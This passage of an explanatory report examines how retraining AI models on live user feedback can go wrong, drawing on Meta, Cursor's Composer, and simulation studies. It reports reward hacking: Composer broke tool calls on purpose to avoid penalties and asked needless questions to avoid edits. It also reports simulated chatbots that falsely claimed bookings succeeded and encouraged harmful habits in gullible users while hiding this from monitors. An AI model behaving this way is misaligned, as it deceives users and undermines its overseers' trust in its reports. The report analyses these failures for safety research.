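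Version 12 showed that a reward model's scores can rise while actual use falls. In 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's, but on internal prompts it did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, the number of people engaging hardly changed, and they used the characters 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard against the reward model and adopted a limit of 65% for later versions. The limit is only a rough guide, since version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and was one of the most successful.

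Nie and colleagues also decided against using predicted thumbs-up ratings directly as a reward, because people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common. Han and colleagues found the same bias with hearts. Nie and colleagues instead made annotators' preferences the main reward and used predicted ratings only to help select replies for the training set. Meta still judged each version by engagement, so a habit that kept people talking could survive without being directly rewarded.

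Repeated rounds of training can also pass on habits through the recorded conversations, because a model tends to copy the style of earlier messages, including those its predecessor wrote. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. If farewells spread in the same way, engineers would have to clean the recorded conversations as well as correct the heart model to stop them.

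Training on old conversations instead is less effective. Prompts from the latest version's traffic raised use by 10.6% compared with prompts from earlier versions. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of comparisons from its newest batch of data, but on only 57.2% from a batch collected the following month.

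The published results leave the effect on safety unclear. False refusals on user prompts fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rose to 20.4% in version 15. Meta required every release to pass automated safety tests and attacks by human testers, but Nie and colleagues give no rate of unsafe replies for each version. The models may have become better at recognising harmless requests or begun refusing all kinds of requests less often. In the heart experiment, the moderate version had fewer false refusals and more safety violations than the baseline.

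## Cursor's coding model, retrained every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent that reads a developer's files, edits them and runs commands. In March 2026 it described a retraining loop that can release a new version of Composer, its own model for this work, every five hours, whereas Meta tested each version of its AI characters on users for a week. The loop updates the version of Composer that people use through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

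### From users' responses to a new checkpoint

Cursor calls the method "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning) and first used it on its autocomplete model, Tab. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle for Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs its evaluation suites on the new checkpoint and releases it if they show no significant regressions.

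By this stage Composer has already learned to reason and use tools in simulated coding sessions. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says a model has to be good before real-time training can start, because nobody would use a bad one and give feedback on it. Cursor adds training on real use because it can simulate a developer's computer well but not the developer. Cassano also says that models sometimes detect that an environment is fake and behave differently in it.

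The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. With older data, training can overshoot. Suppose a checkpoint asks a clarifying question on 10% of requests, its data shows that users would welcome more, and training raises the share to 30%. A second round on the same data would raise it further, although users of the new version may already find the questions tiresome, which only fresh data would show. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training makes a behaviour more likely to go past the point where it helps.

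Real use provides weaker evidence per task than simulation does. In simulation, Cursor can have the model try one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training. A real request produces only one attempt, and the developer may undo a good edit after changing plans. Cursor therefore needs large batches to see any progress. A failed attempt in real use also wastes a customer's time, not just computing time as in simulation.

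### What the A/B test measured

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and published three results.

| Measurement | Change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Users who give up without complaining |
| Latency, or waiting time | −10.3% | Useful checks that the model no longer makes |

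The improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. For example, if the first figure is a relative change and users previously kept 80% of edits, they would now keep 81.8%.

The test's measurements also resemble the rewards. Cursor bases part of Composer's reward on its edits, and Cassano says the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's work. The test is therefore poor evidence that the company rewards the right things, as OpenAI's was in April 2025.

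Security flaws are the clearest example of this gap. Suppose a developer asks for a page that looks up customers by name, and the model writes code that puts the visitor's input directly into a database command. The page works for ordinary names, so the developer keeps the edit and doesn't complain. But an attacker could type a command instead of a name and download the whole database. If the model also wrote the code quickly, the edit would count as a success on all three measurements.

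### Broken tool calls that cost nothing

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

The invented scores below show the incentive. A success earns 1 and a failure earns −1.

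| Task | Chance of success | Average reward for a real attempt | Broken call, example discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard | 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

On the hard task, a broken call does 0.6 better than a real attempt. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer as breaking the calls deliberately, but the behavior doesn't require a plan. Each time a real attempt at a hard task failed, training made such attempts less likely. Examples with broken calls were discarded, so they changed no weights and training never made broken calls less likely. As a result, broken calls made up a growing share of what the model did.

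Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. With that change, a real attempt gets a higher reward on both tasks in the table. Cursor has not explained how it noticed the problem. Users must have seen some of these failures, but their reactions couldn't correct the model while Cursor was discarding the examples.

Any rule that removes examples from training can give the model the same way to avoid penalties. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) discusses whether to leave out simulated attempts that exceed the maximum length. Another research team had left them out and found that outputs grew too quickly, perhaps because the model could avoid the penalty for a failing attempt by running over the limit. Cursor kept such attempts in, though its stated reason was that leaving them out had not helped in small trials.

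### Questions instead of edits

The second hack exploited the part of the reward that came from edits. Composer could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants questions when a request is ambiguous. But the incentive to avoid risky edits never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

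They do not describe the quirk. One simple reward with this property is -1 when the user undoes an edit and 0 otherwise. The last column of this invented example also subtracts 0.2 for each question.

| Request | Chance that the user undoes the edit | Average reward for editing | Reward for asking, no charge | Reward for asking, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | −0.05 | 0 | −0.20 |
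| Ambiguous | 50% | −0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |

Without the penalty for asking, the model scores highest by asking even when the request is clear. With it, the model scores highest by editing on the clear request and asking about the ambiguous one. A penalty of 0.6 would be too large, because the model would then score highest by editing in both cases, and Cursor also wants to avoid over-eager editing. Meta's reward for hearts also discouraged questions.

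Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. It has not published the new formula.

The persistence rate, one of the three A/B measurements, could have made this hack look like progress. Suppose users make 70 easy requests, where they keep 95% of edits, and 30 risky ones, where they keep half. A model that edits every time makes 100 edits, and users keep 81.5 of them on average. If the model instead asks a question on 20 of the risky requests and makes no edit, it makes 80 edits in total and users keep 71.5 on average, or 89%. The persistence rate rises by about eight percentage points, but users get ten fewer useful edits. To catch this, Cursor would also have to track how often the model makes edits.

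### Whether real users make cheating harder

Cursor accepts that reward hacking is a bigger risk in real-time training, because a model can exploit faults at any step from collecting the data to calculating the reward. But it argues that cheating is also harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will object, whereas in simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score.

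Some of Cursor's own experience supports this. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published by Cursor in May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a codebase and had the model rebuild it. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover Python type-checking cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both with agentic monitoring tools. Such tricks would rarely work in real use, since a developer who wants a new feature has no deleted original to recover. During simulated training, Composer 2 also began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, which a developer would see immediately.

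But real users did not prevent either of the two hacks in the real-time loop. Each ended when engineers changed how Cursor turned behaviour into rewards. Jackson and colleagues state the condition on which Cursor's argument depends: "If our reward truly captures what users want". When it doesn't, users may be unhappy without the model receiving a lower score.

Hidden faults are a harder problem because they may not make users unhappy until much later. In a hypothetical example, users keep 90% of the edits a model writes in a careful style. A quicker style is shorter and easier to read, and users would keep 92% of those edits if they noticed no flaws, but one in ten has a security flaw. If developers spot 5% of the flaws before Cursor calculates the reward, and reject those edits, they still keep about 91.5% of the quick edits, so training favours the quick style. Training would favour the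 careful style only if developers spotted more than about 22% of the flaws in time.

They have little time to do so. Most interactions with Composer are short, and Cursor receives feedback within an hour of an edit. If someone finds a flaw a week later, the checkpoint that produced it may be more than 30 versions old. Cursor does sell tools for finding such problems. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka, September 2026) announced one bot that looks for security issues in a codebase and another that monitors a change in production and flags regressions. Cursor could use their findings as a delayed reward signal, though the data would no longer be on-policy.

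The users who could catch hidden faults may also be missing from the data. Cursor doesn't train on data from customers who have Privacy Mode on, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When the mode is off, it may use their code, prompts and editor actions, according to the policy text that the tracking site ConductAtlas captured in September 2026. Cursor turns the mode on by default for Enterprise teams. Large companies are more likely to have security staff who review code, so the training data probably comes mostly from developers with less of that support. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) similarly lets the company train on individual customers' use of its Copilot assistant unless they opt out, but excludes enterprise accounts.

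### What fits into five hours

Cursor has to collect data, train the model and test it within the five hours. Automated testing can still be extensive, because Cursor can run many tests at once. CursorBench, the only test suite that Jackson and colleagues name, uses tasks from real coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. The typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code and is described in only 390 characters.

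The technical report lists further tests of how Composer handles ambiguous prompts, follows instructions and responds to interruptions, whether it refrains from editing when the user only wants an answer, and how good its code and comments are. These tests are relevant to the question-asking hack and could show whether a repair had gone too far. But the list includes no test for security flaws or harmful requests. Cursor has not said which of these tests it runs on every checkpoint, or how large a drop in scores would block a release.

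Detecting rare faults takes more testing than a short cycle easily allows. If one checkpoint introduces a security flaw in one task per 1,000 and the next does so in two, engineers would have to test each on about 23,500 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a test of 500 tasks, the worse checkpoint would produce no flaws more than a third of the time. Regressions too small to make a checkpoint fail any single test can also add up over many releases.

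Expert testing takes longer still. Experienced testers sensed a problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update, but people cannot do that work properly on four or five checkpoints a day. Cursor could give experts one checkpoint a week while the loop continued, but about 30 others would reach users between reviews. Cursor could also slow the loop, but its training data would then be staler.

Longer tasks may force Cursor to retrain less often anyway. Cassano expects to shorten the interval at first and then lengthen it as agents work for longer, since an eight-hour task cannot finish within a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but to show more clearly whether the work succeeded, because the user judges a finished piece of work. But Cassano points out that it becomes harder to tell which of the model's many steps were responsible for the result.

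A private test can also lose its value through a mistake. Cursor had described CursorBench as uncontaminated because its tasks did not come from public code. In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier snapshot of the company's codebase had accidentally been included in its next model's training data. Cursor left CursorBench out of the published comparison and said the exact effect was unclear. A retraining loop could cause the same problem if the engineers whose sessions supply the test tasks also contribute training data as users.

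### Cursor's data in the Grok models

Cursor developed Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, and trained it on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (The Information, *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*). By the end of November, the Cursor product had taken the name of SpaceXAI's own coding agent, Grok Build, but kept Cursor's agent software (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

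Collecting the data carries its own risks. In July, before that change of name, a security researcher found that Grok Build was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required. SpaceXAI promised to delete everything uploaded until then, but Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that developers whose code contained passwords or access keys might still have to replace them.

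The announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 do not mention real-time RL, and neither does Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, which announced Grok 4.5's late-2026 successor. It is therefore unclear whether Cursor has updated any of these models every few hours. The Grok models do show that slower releases leave time to publish and correct test results. Forkast reported that Grok 4.5 launched without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, though SpaceXAI has published one. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers cybersecurity, security review of code, attempts to bypass safeguards, honesty and sycophancy. Unless it states otherwise, the results apply to "the final deployed checkpoint". SpaceXAI corrected several of them, including those on hacking and self-harm, five days after publication, enough time for Cursor's five-hour loop to release 24 checkpoints.

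It is less certain how long the "final" model stays unchanged. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated for Grok 4.6, gives June 2026 as the latest date of the training data but adds that the model is "continuously refined on new data after this date". If SpaceXAI releases the refined weights under the same name, the results in the model card describe an earlier checkpoint. The phrase may instead refer to work on later models, such as Grok 4.7, which has its own model card.

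## Three simulations of repeated deployment and retraining

Outsiders see little of what happens inside a company's retraining loop. Meta's experiment with hearts covered only one round, and Cursor has run many rounds but published little about them. Researchers who simulate a loop can run it for many rounds, decide how the users behave and test every version. They have simulated loops involving chatbot users, planning puzzles and intensive care patients.

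### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on ratings from simulated users. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the current version talked to users played by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups and repeated the process with the new version, so each round used on-policy data. They stopped when the average rating levelled off.

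| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit and leave out its risks |
| Booking | A flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Report a successful booking, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
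| Advice | Guidance on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | A view on a contested issue | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the opinion |

The original model's replies were mostly harmless, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on how to avoid being noticed.

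In the booking simulation, even a skeptical user might give a high rating to a chatbot that falsely reported success, because users couldn't see the tool's error message. They would learn that the booking had failed only at the airport, long after rating the chatbot. Cursor's reward can miss security flaws for the same reason.

### Two users in a hundred

In real conversations about addiction, many people would rate honest advice above encouragement. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. The chatbot received notes on each user, much like ChatGPT's memory. Users described in the notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded sound advice.

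Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An example with made-up ratings shows why such a small group can matter.

| The model's behaviour | Rating from independent users (98%) | Rating from exploitable users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
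| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouraging only with exploitable users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Selective encouragement earns the highest average, so training favours it whenever the model can tell the two groups apart. The average is only 0.12 higher than for a candid model, which a company would probably see as a slight improvement. Reading a random sample of conversations might also miss the problem. A reviewer who read 100 would find two exploitable users on average, with a 13% chance of finding none.

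Removing words such as "gullible" from the notes would not help much. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were exploitable and the notes distinguished them only by favourite colour. The model learned to encourage people who liked red, faster than it had learned from descriptions of their character. In another version, the opening messages gave no clue, so the model could only tell users apart by how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and in 20% of those with other users.

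### Two remedies and three tests

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety examples from two public collections into every round. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only a little.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter. One prompted the judge only to decide whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, and another gave it a set of written principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

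In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge missed many of these cases, although its instructions explained that users could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed the obviously harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still produced clearly harmful behaviour.

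The researchers also ran three standard tests on the trained models. One sycophancy test measures whether the model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics become kinder when the user claims to like the work. The toxicity test measures how offensive the model's sentence completions are. Training on ratings often had no effect on these scores. When only 2% of users had been exploitable, the trained model's scores matched the original's.

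The tests missed the change because they didn't include the situations that produced it, such as a lonely gambler asking for permission or a booking that fails without the user seeing it. Mixing in safety examples improved the test scores, but the model remained as harmful in therapy conversations, so a company relying on these tests would have concluded that the remedy worked.

The harmful behaviour did carry over to related situations. A model trained only in the advice setting also falsely reported successful bookings. Tests therefore need to resemble the conversations the model learned from. OpenAI's 2026 method of replaying recent conversations comes closer to this.

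Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When a trained model was made to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that searched for openly stated bad intentions would have missed most of the harmful advice.

### How far the result carries over to real users

The simulation shows that this kind of training can produce selective harm, but not how often it does so in real products. A language model played every user, and the booking tool failed every time. In the advice setting, simulated users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and rewarded the chatbot within the same conversation, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The main model was small even by 2024 standards. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviours, but today's leading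 models are far more capable and have had different safety training.

Evidence from real users, in OpenAI's April 2025 update and Meta's experiment with hearts, has since supported part of the result. Neither company reported whether the model treated easily influenced people differently from everyone else, so the evidence for selective targeting still comes from simulation. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that malicious users can also corrupt feedback data.

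In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. This suggests that longer training can strengthen a general tendency to pursue reward, as well as particular habits such as flattery. The run included no safety training, however, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models.

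### A reward that nobody wrote down

A company can also create a retraining loop without collecting any ratings. People post some of a chatbot's answers online, and the developer later trains a new model on text from the web. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) argues that GPT-3.5 learned from GPT-3's output this way. People are more likely to post answers that worked, so their choices filter the training data.

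The researchers simulated this with planning puzzles, where a program can check every answer. They used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and 1,000 tasks in each of three domains. The model rearranges stacks of blocks in Blocksworld, plans the work of robots on Mars in Rovers, and pushes boxes around a grid without trapping them in Sokoban. The model attempted every task, and the program discarded the failures. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the successful attempts, including those from earlier generations of the model. When a task had several solutions, they kept the one with the fewest steps.

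After five generations, the model solved 196% more tasks than the original in Blocksworld, 401% more in Rovers and 196% more in Sokoban. The researchers also repeated the Blocksworld experiment without discarding the failures.

| Generation | Tasks solved out of 1,000, trained only on checked solutions | Tasks solved out of 1,000, trained on unchecked answers too |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 52 |
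| 1 | 110 | 71 |
| 3 | 149 | 84 |
| 5 | 154 | 79 |

The check accounted for most of the improvement, even though it left only 356 solutions for training the fifth generation, compared with 4,017 unchecked answers in the other version. Most of the gain came in the first three generations, and the final model still failed on about 85% of the tasks.

Corrêa and colleagues tested each generation on the same tasks that supplied its training data, so memorised solutions may account for some of the gain, but they can't account for all of it. The fifth generation had trained on one solution to each of 356 tasks, yet it solved only 154 on average. Later generations also found plans of up to about 35 steps in Blocksworld, whereas the original model's plans mostly had no more than 20. A test on new tasks would have measured the improvement more clearly.

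### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

The researchers also proved that training on checked solutions is a special case of reinforcement learning. For each attempt *i*, let *g*ᵢ be the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, multiplies each *g*ᵢ by the attempt's reward *R*ᵢ and averages over all *N* attempts:

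(*R*₁*g*₁ + *R*₂*g*₂ + … + *R*ₙ*g*ₙ) / *N*

If the reward is 1 for an attempt that passes the check and 0 for one that fails, the failures drop out of the sum, leaving the *g*ᵢ of the successful attempts, divided by *N*. Ordinary fine-tuning on the *K* successful attempts uses the same sum divided by *K*, so the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. In the first Blocksworld round, about 52 of 1,000 attempts passed, so the reinforcement learning step would be about 5.2% as long as the fine-tuning step. Engineers could cancel that difference by changing the learning rate.

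This first step of the proof covers attempts by the current model. A second step extends it to solutions from earlier generations, which act like rewarded attempts with adjusted weights. A solution gets more weight if the earlier model was more likely to write it than the current one is. The proof uses a yes-or-no reward, but keeping only the shortest plan in practice also favors brevity.

The proof matters outside puzzles because any filter on a model's output can act as a reward, even if nobody intended it or listed it as a training goal. Suppose a chatbot answers health questions confidently half the time and cautiously the other half. People post 12% of the confident answers online and 4% of the cautious ones, so confident answers make up 75% of what they post. If each new model learns to write in the proportions people posted, and their habits stay the same, that share rises to 90% in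 the next round and 96% in the one after.

Corrêa and colleagues warn that the unstated reward could conflict with a model's safety training, and that a biased check could add to the model's bias in every generation. They also mention model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses the rarer kinds of output, but they saw no sign of it when they continued to ten generations. They measured the planning gains but did not test whether any generation had become less safe.

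The argument about unstated rewards is still convincing, because it follows from the proof and the fact that people don't post answers at random. The amount of harm depends on what people select for. The checker in the puzzles accepted only valid plans, but people sharing health advice may not know whether it is right.

### Patients whose treatment changed the record

A model can also spoil its training data by being useful. If a hospital model warns that a patient is likely to die, and doctors respond with treatment that saves the patient, the medical record shows the warning signs followed by survival. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues call this a label inversion in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), because the model's success reverses the outcome it would have learned from. The final version appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023.

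In an invented example, 1,000 patients arrive with high lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Without early treatment, 400 of them would die, compared with 50 in every 1,000 patients whose lactate is normal. Version 1 of the model flags high lactate, and early treatment saves 360 of the 400 who would have died.

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 patients with high lactate | Deaths per 1,000 patients with normal lactate | What a model trained on these records learns |
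|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 400 | 50 | High lactate is dangerous |
| Version 1 in use | 40 | 50 | High lactate is slightly safer than normal lactate |
| Version 2 in use | 400 | 50 | High lactate is dangerous |

Engineers train version 2 only on records from the second period, so it stops flagging high lactate. Doctors no longer treat these patients early, and deaths return to 400. Every record is accurate, but none shows what would have happened without the warning. A driver-assistance system could have the same problem if its warnings prevented crashes at a dangerous bend and engineers then trained it on crash records.

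Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of the effect using data from 130,000 critical care admissions in Boston and New York. In the first simulation, they divided the records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death after admission to intensive care. They simulated its deployment in the next period by changing the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients it had correctly flagged. Then they retrained it and repeated the process. They set each version to flag 90% of the patients who died, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag.

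The second simulation began with a model that predicts acute kidney injury. Preventing such an injury can also prevent a later death, so using this model changed the records that the researchers then used to train a new model to predict deaths. The third simulation ran two models at once, without retraining. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's prediction out of date.

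| Simulation and measurement | Share of correct warnings that had an effect | Without the effect | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death model after one retraining, specificity | 5% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| New death model after use of a kidney model, specificity | 50% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Two models at once, share of death predictions both right and still valid | 75% | 0.49 | 0.35 |

In the first two rows, an effect means that the warning prevented the outcome, while in the third it means only that staff changed the patient's care. Across all the conditions in the final study, retraining reduced the first model's specificity by 9% to 39%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The loss was 8% to 15% in the second simulation, and in the third, the two models reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These are relative changes,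 so the drop in specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 counts as 39%. Among 1,000 survivors, that drop raises the number of false alarms from 560 to 730.

That drop is surprisingly large for a model whose warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths it had correctly predicted. In the lactate example, preventing 5% would leave 380 deaths instead of 400, and the sign would still look very dangerous. One reason may be that the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model had correctly rated safe died because staff paid them less attention.

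If 10% of patients die, this assumption changes about as many records as successful treatment does. Among 1,000 patients, the model correctly flags 90 who would die, and treatment saves four or five of them. It also correctly clears 396 who would survive, but about four of them die from neglect. A model that has to catch 90% of deaths may need a much lower threshold to include patients who looked safe, which produces many more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues conclude that retraining can impair a model even with little or no neglect, but the 39% figure does not measure the effect of successful treatment alone.

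The researchers tried to repair the data in two ways, by giving the model data on which patients staff had treated because of a prediction and by leaving those patients out of the training set. Neither fully restored performance. Both require hospitals to record which predictions their staff acted on, and the researchers urge hospitals to start doing so. Without such records, a hospital might have to exclude every patient the model had flagged, and those are the patients the model most needs to learn from.

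### When retraining helps and when it does harm

Other hospital simulations favour retraining. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six simulated years, the model had a 0.875 chance of ranking an admitted patient above one who went home if it was never retrained, and a 0.893 chance if it was retrained every six months. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that weekly retraining also made probability estimates more accurate, lowering the Brier score, which averages the squared errors, to 0.113 from 0.123 for a fixed model.

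These results are consistent with Vaid's. Both admission studies simulated predictions on existing records, so the predictions could not affect what doctors did. Patients and practices changed for other reasons, including the pandemic, and newer data described them better. Retraining is most likely to do harm when the model has changed the outcomes it learns from. If a hospital's patients are changing and its model is also preventing deaths, retraining would bring both the benefit of newer data and the harm of learning from altered outcomes.

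Falling accuracy alone is also a poor reason to retrain. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone in time, the patient's blood pressure doesn't fall, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Retraining the model to correct this apparent error will weaken warnings that were working.

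*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate while its use harms patients. For example, doctors might withhold an aggressive treatment from patients who are predicted to die, and their deaths would then confirm the prediction. Hospitals therefore need to measure what happens to patients as well as how often predictions come true.

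Vaid's co-author Girish Nadkarni says in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that hospitals' predictive models need regular maintenance, but that people should not regard them as unreliable. Vaid adds that the findings also apply to predictive models outside health care.

### Whether safety training survives

The chatbot simulation suggests that new training can easily override a model's safety training, as does Fraser and colleagues' experiment with harmless fine-tuning. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected a similar result for agents but found that most of the safety gains remained.

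Plaut used 144 simulated tasks in which an agent can do damage while carrying out a reasonable request. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new amount. The safe response is to ask for the amount instead of guessing. Graders scored safety and helpfulness separately, from 0 to 3. The four open models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, scored poorly on safety at first even though their makers had given them safety training. Plaut therefore trained them for safety on these tasks, then trained them for helpfulness.

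On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after helpfulness training. This figure comes from comparing models trained for safety only, for helpfulness only, and for safety and then helpfulness. If their safety scores were 2.40, 1.40 and 2.24, the share remaining would be (2.24 − 1.40) / (2.40 − 1.40), or 84%. Results for individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and the figure above 100% may be due to chance. When Plaut reversed the order, safety training erased nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

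The results probably differ from those of the chatbot simulation because the later training rewarded different things. In Plaut's data, helpfulness scores were almost unrelated to safety scores, so training for helpfulness did little to reward or penalize safe behavior. Williams's simulated users gave their highest ratings to harmful replies, so training directly rewarded unsafe behavior. Williams's model also trained on fresh data in every round, so it could build on whatever had just worked, while Plaut's second stage used a fixed set of examples.

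The 84% result is therefore encouraging for companies whose new reward is roughly neutral towards safety, but it gives little reassurance about a loop that rewards approval. The safer agents in Plaut's experiment were also less helpful, and none of the training methods produced a model that did well on both. A company would be tempted to continue training until helpfulness recovered. The experiment does not show whether the model would stay safe if it did, and Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The experiment also covers only one benchmark and one training method.

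### The argument against fixed models

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning after release, a practice called continual learning, if they work in complicated surroundings and still receive a reward signal. They reject the alternative of testing one version thoroughly and leaving it alone, which a company might prefer if retraining carries these risks.

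Their argument starts from four ways a system's situation changes. Its own actions alter what it meets next, as when a recommendation system changes people's tastes. Other things change independently, such as the seasons or the wear in a robot's joints. The operator's goals can change when a new regulation comes into force. And some situations are new because no finite training covers everything. A fixed system will therefore either get worse or need people to step in, and both have safety risks. They allow exceptions such as checkers, where a program already plays perfectly.

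In a small demonstration by Behdin and colleagues, friction builds up in the joint of a simulated pendulum. A fixed controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They also cite Lyft, which in 2021 began using a continually learning system to match drivers with riders. The system brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and shortened waits for riders. Lyft first tested it by alternating between the old and new methods in live service.

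These examples show that continual learning can improve performance. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a poor match between a driver and a rider usually wastes only a few minutes, and the pendulum's reward measures exactly what its designers want. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", but their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions. A company can measure all of these precisely and still reward the wrong thing. The chatbot's ratings in Williams's simulation were also easy to measure, and they rose as its advice became more dangerous.

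Behdin and colleagues are right that a fixed model does not stay equally safe while the world around it changes. This is a reason to update models, but it does not settle how often to do so or who should decide. They want the system to choose when and how to update, and would treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback version in case the system behaves unexpectedly. But if the weights keep changing, engineers have no fixed model to test before release, and monitoring can detect a harmful change only after people have encountered it. Periodic retraining loses some performance between updates but gives people a chance to refuse to release each new version.

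## How much of an old safety record a new version can claim

A company may have driven hundreds of millions of miles with earlier versions but few or none with the version it is about to release. How much the older record supports the new version depends on how rare the feared event is and on what the company can show about the change it made.

### The rule of three

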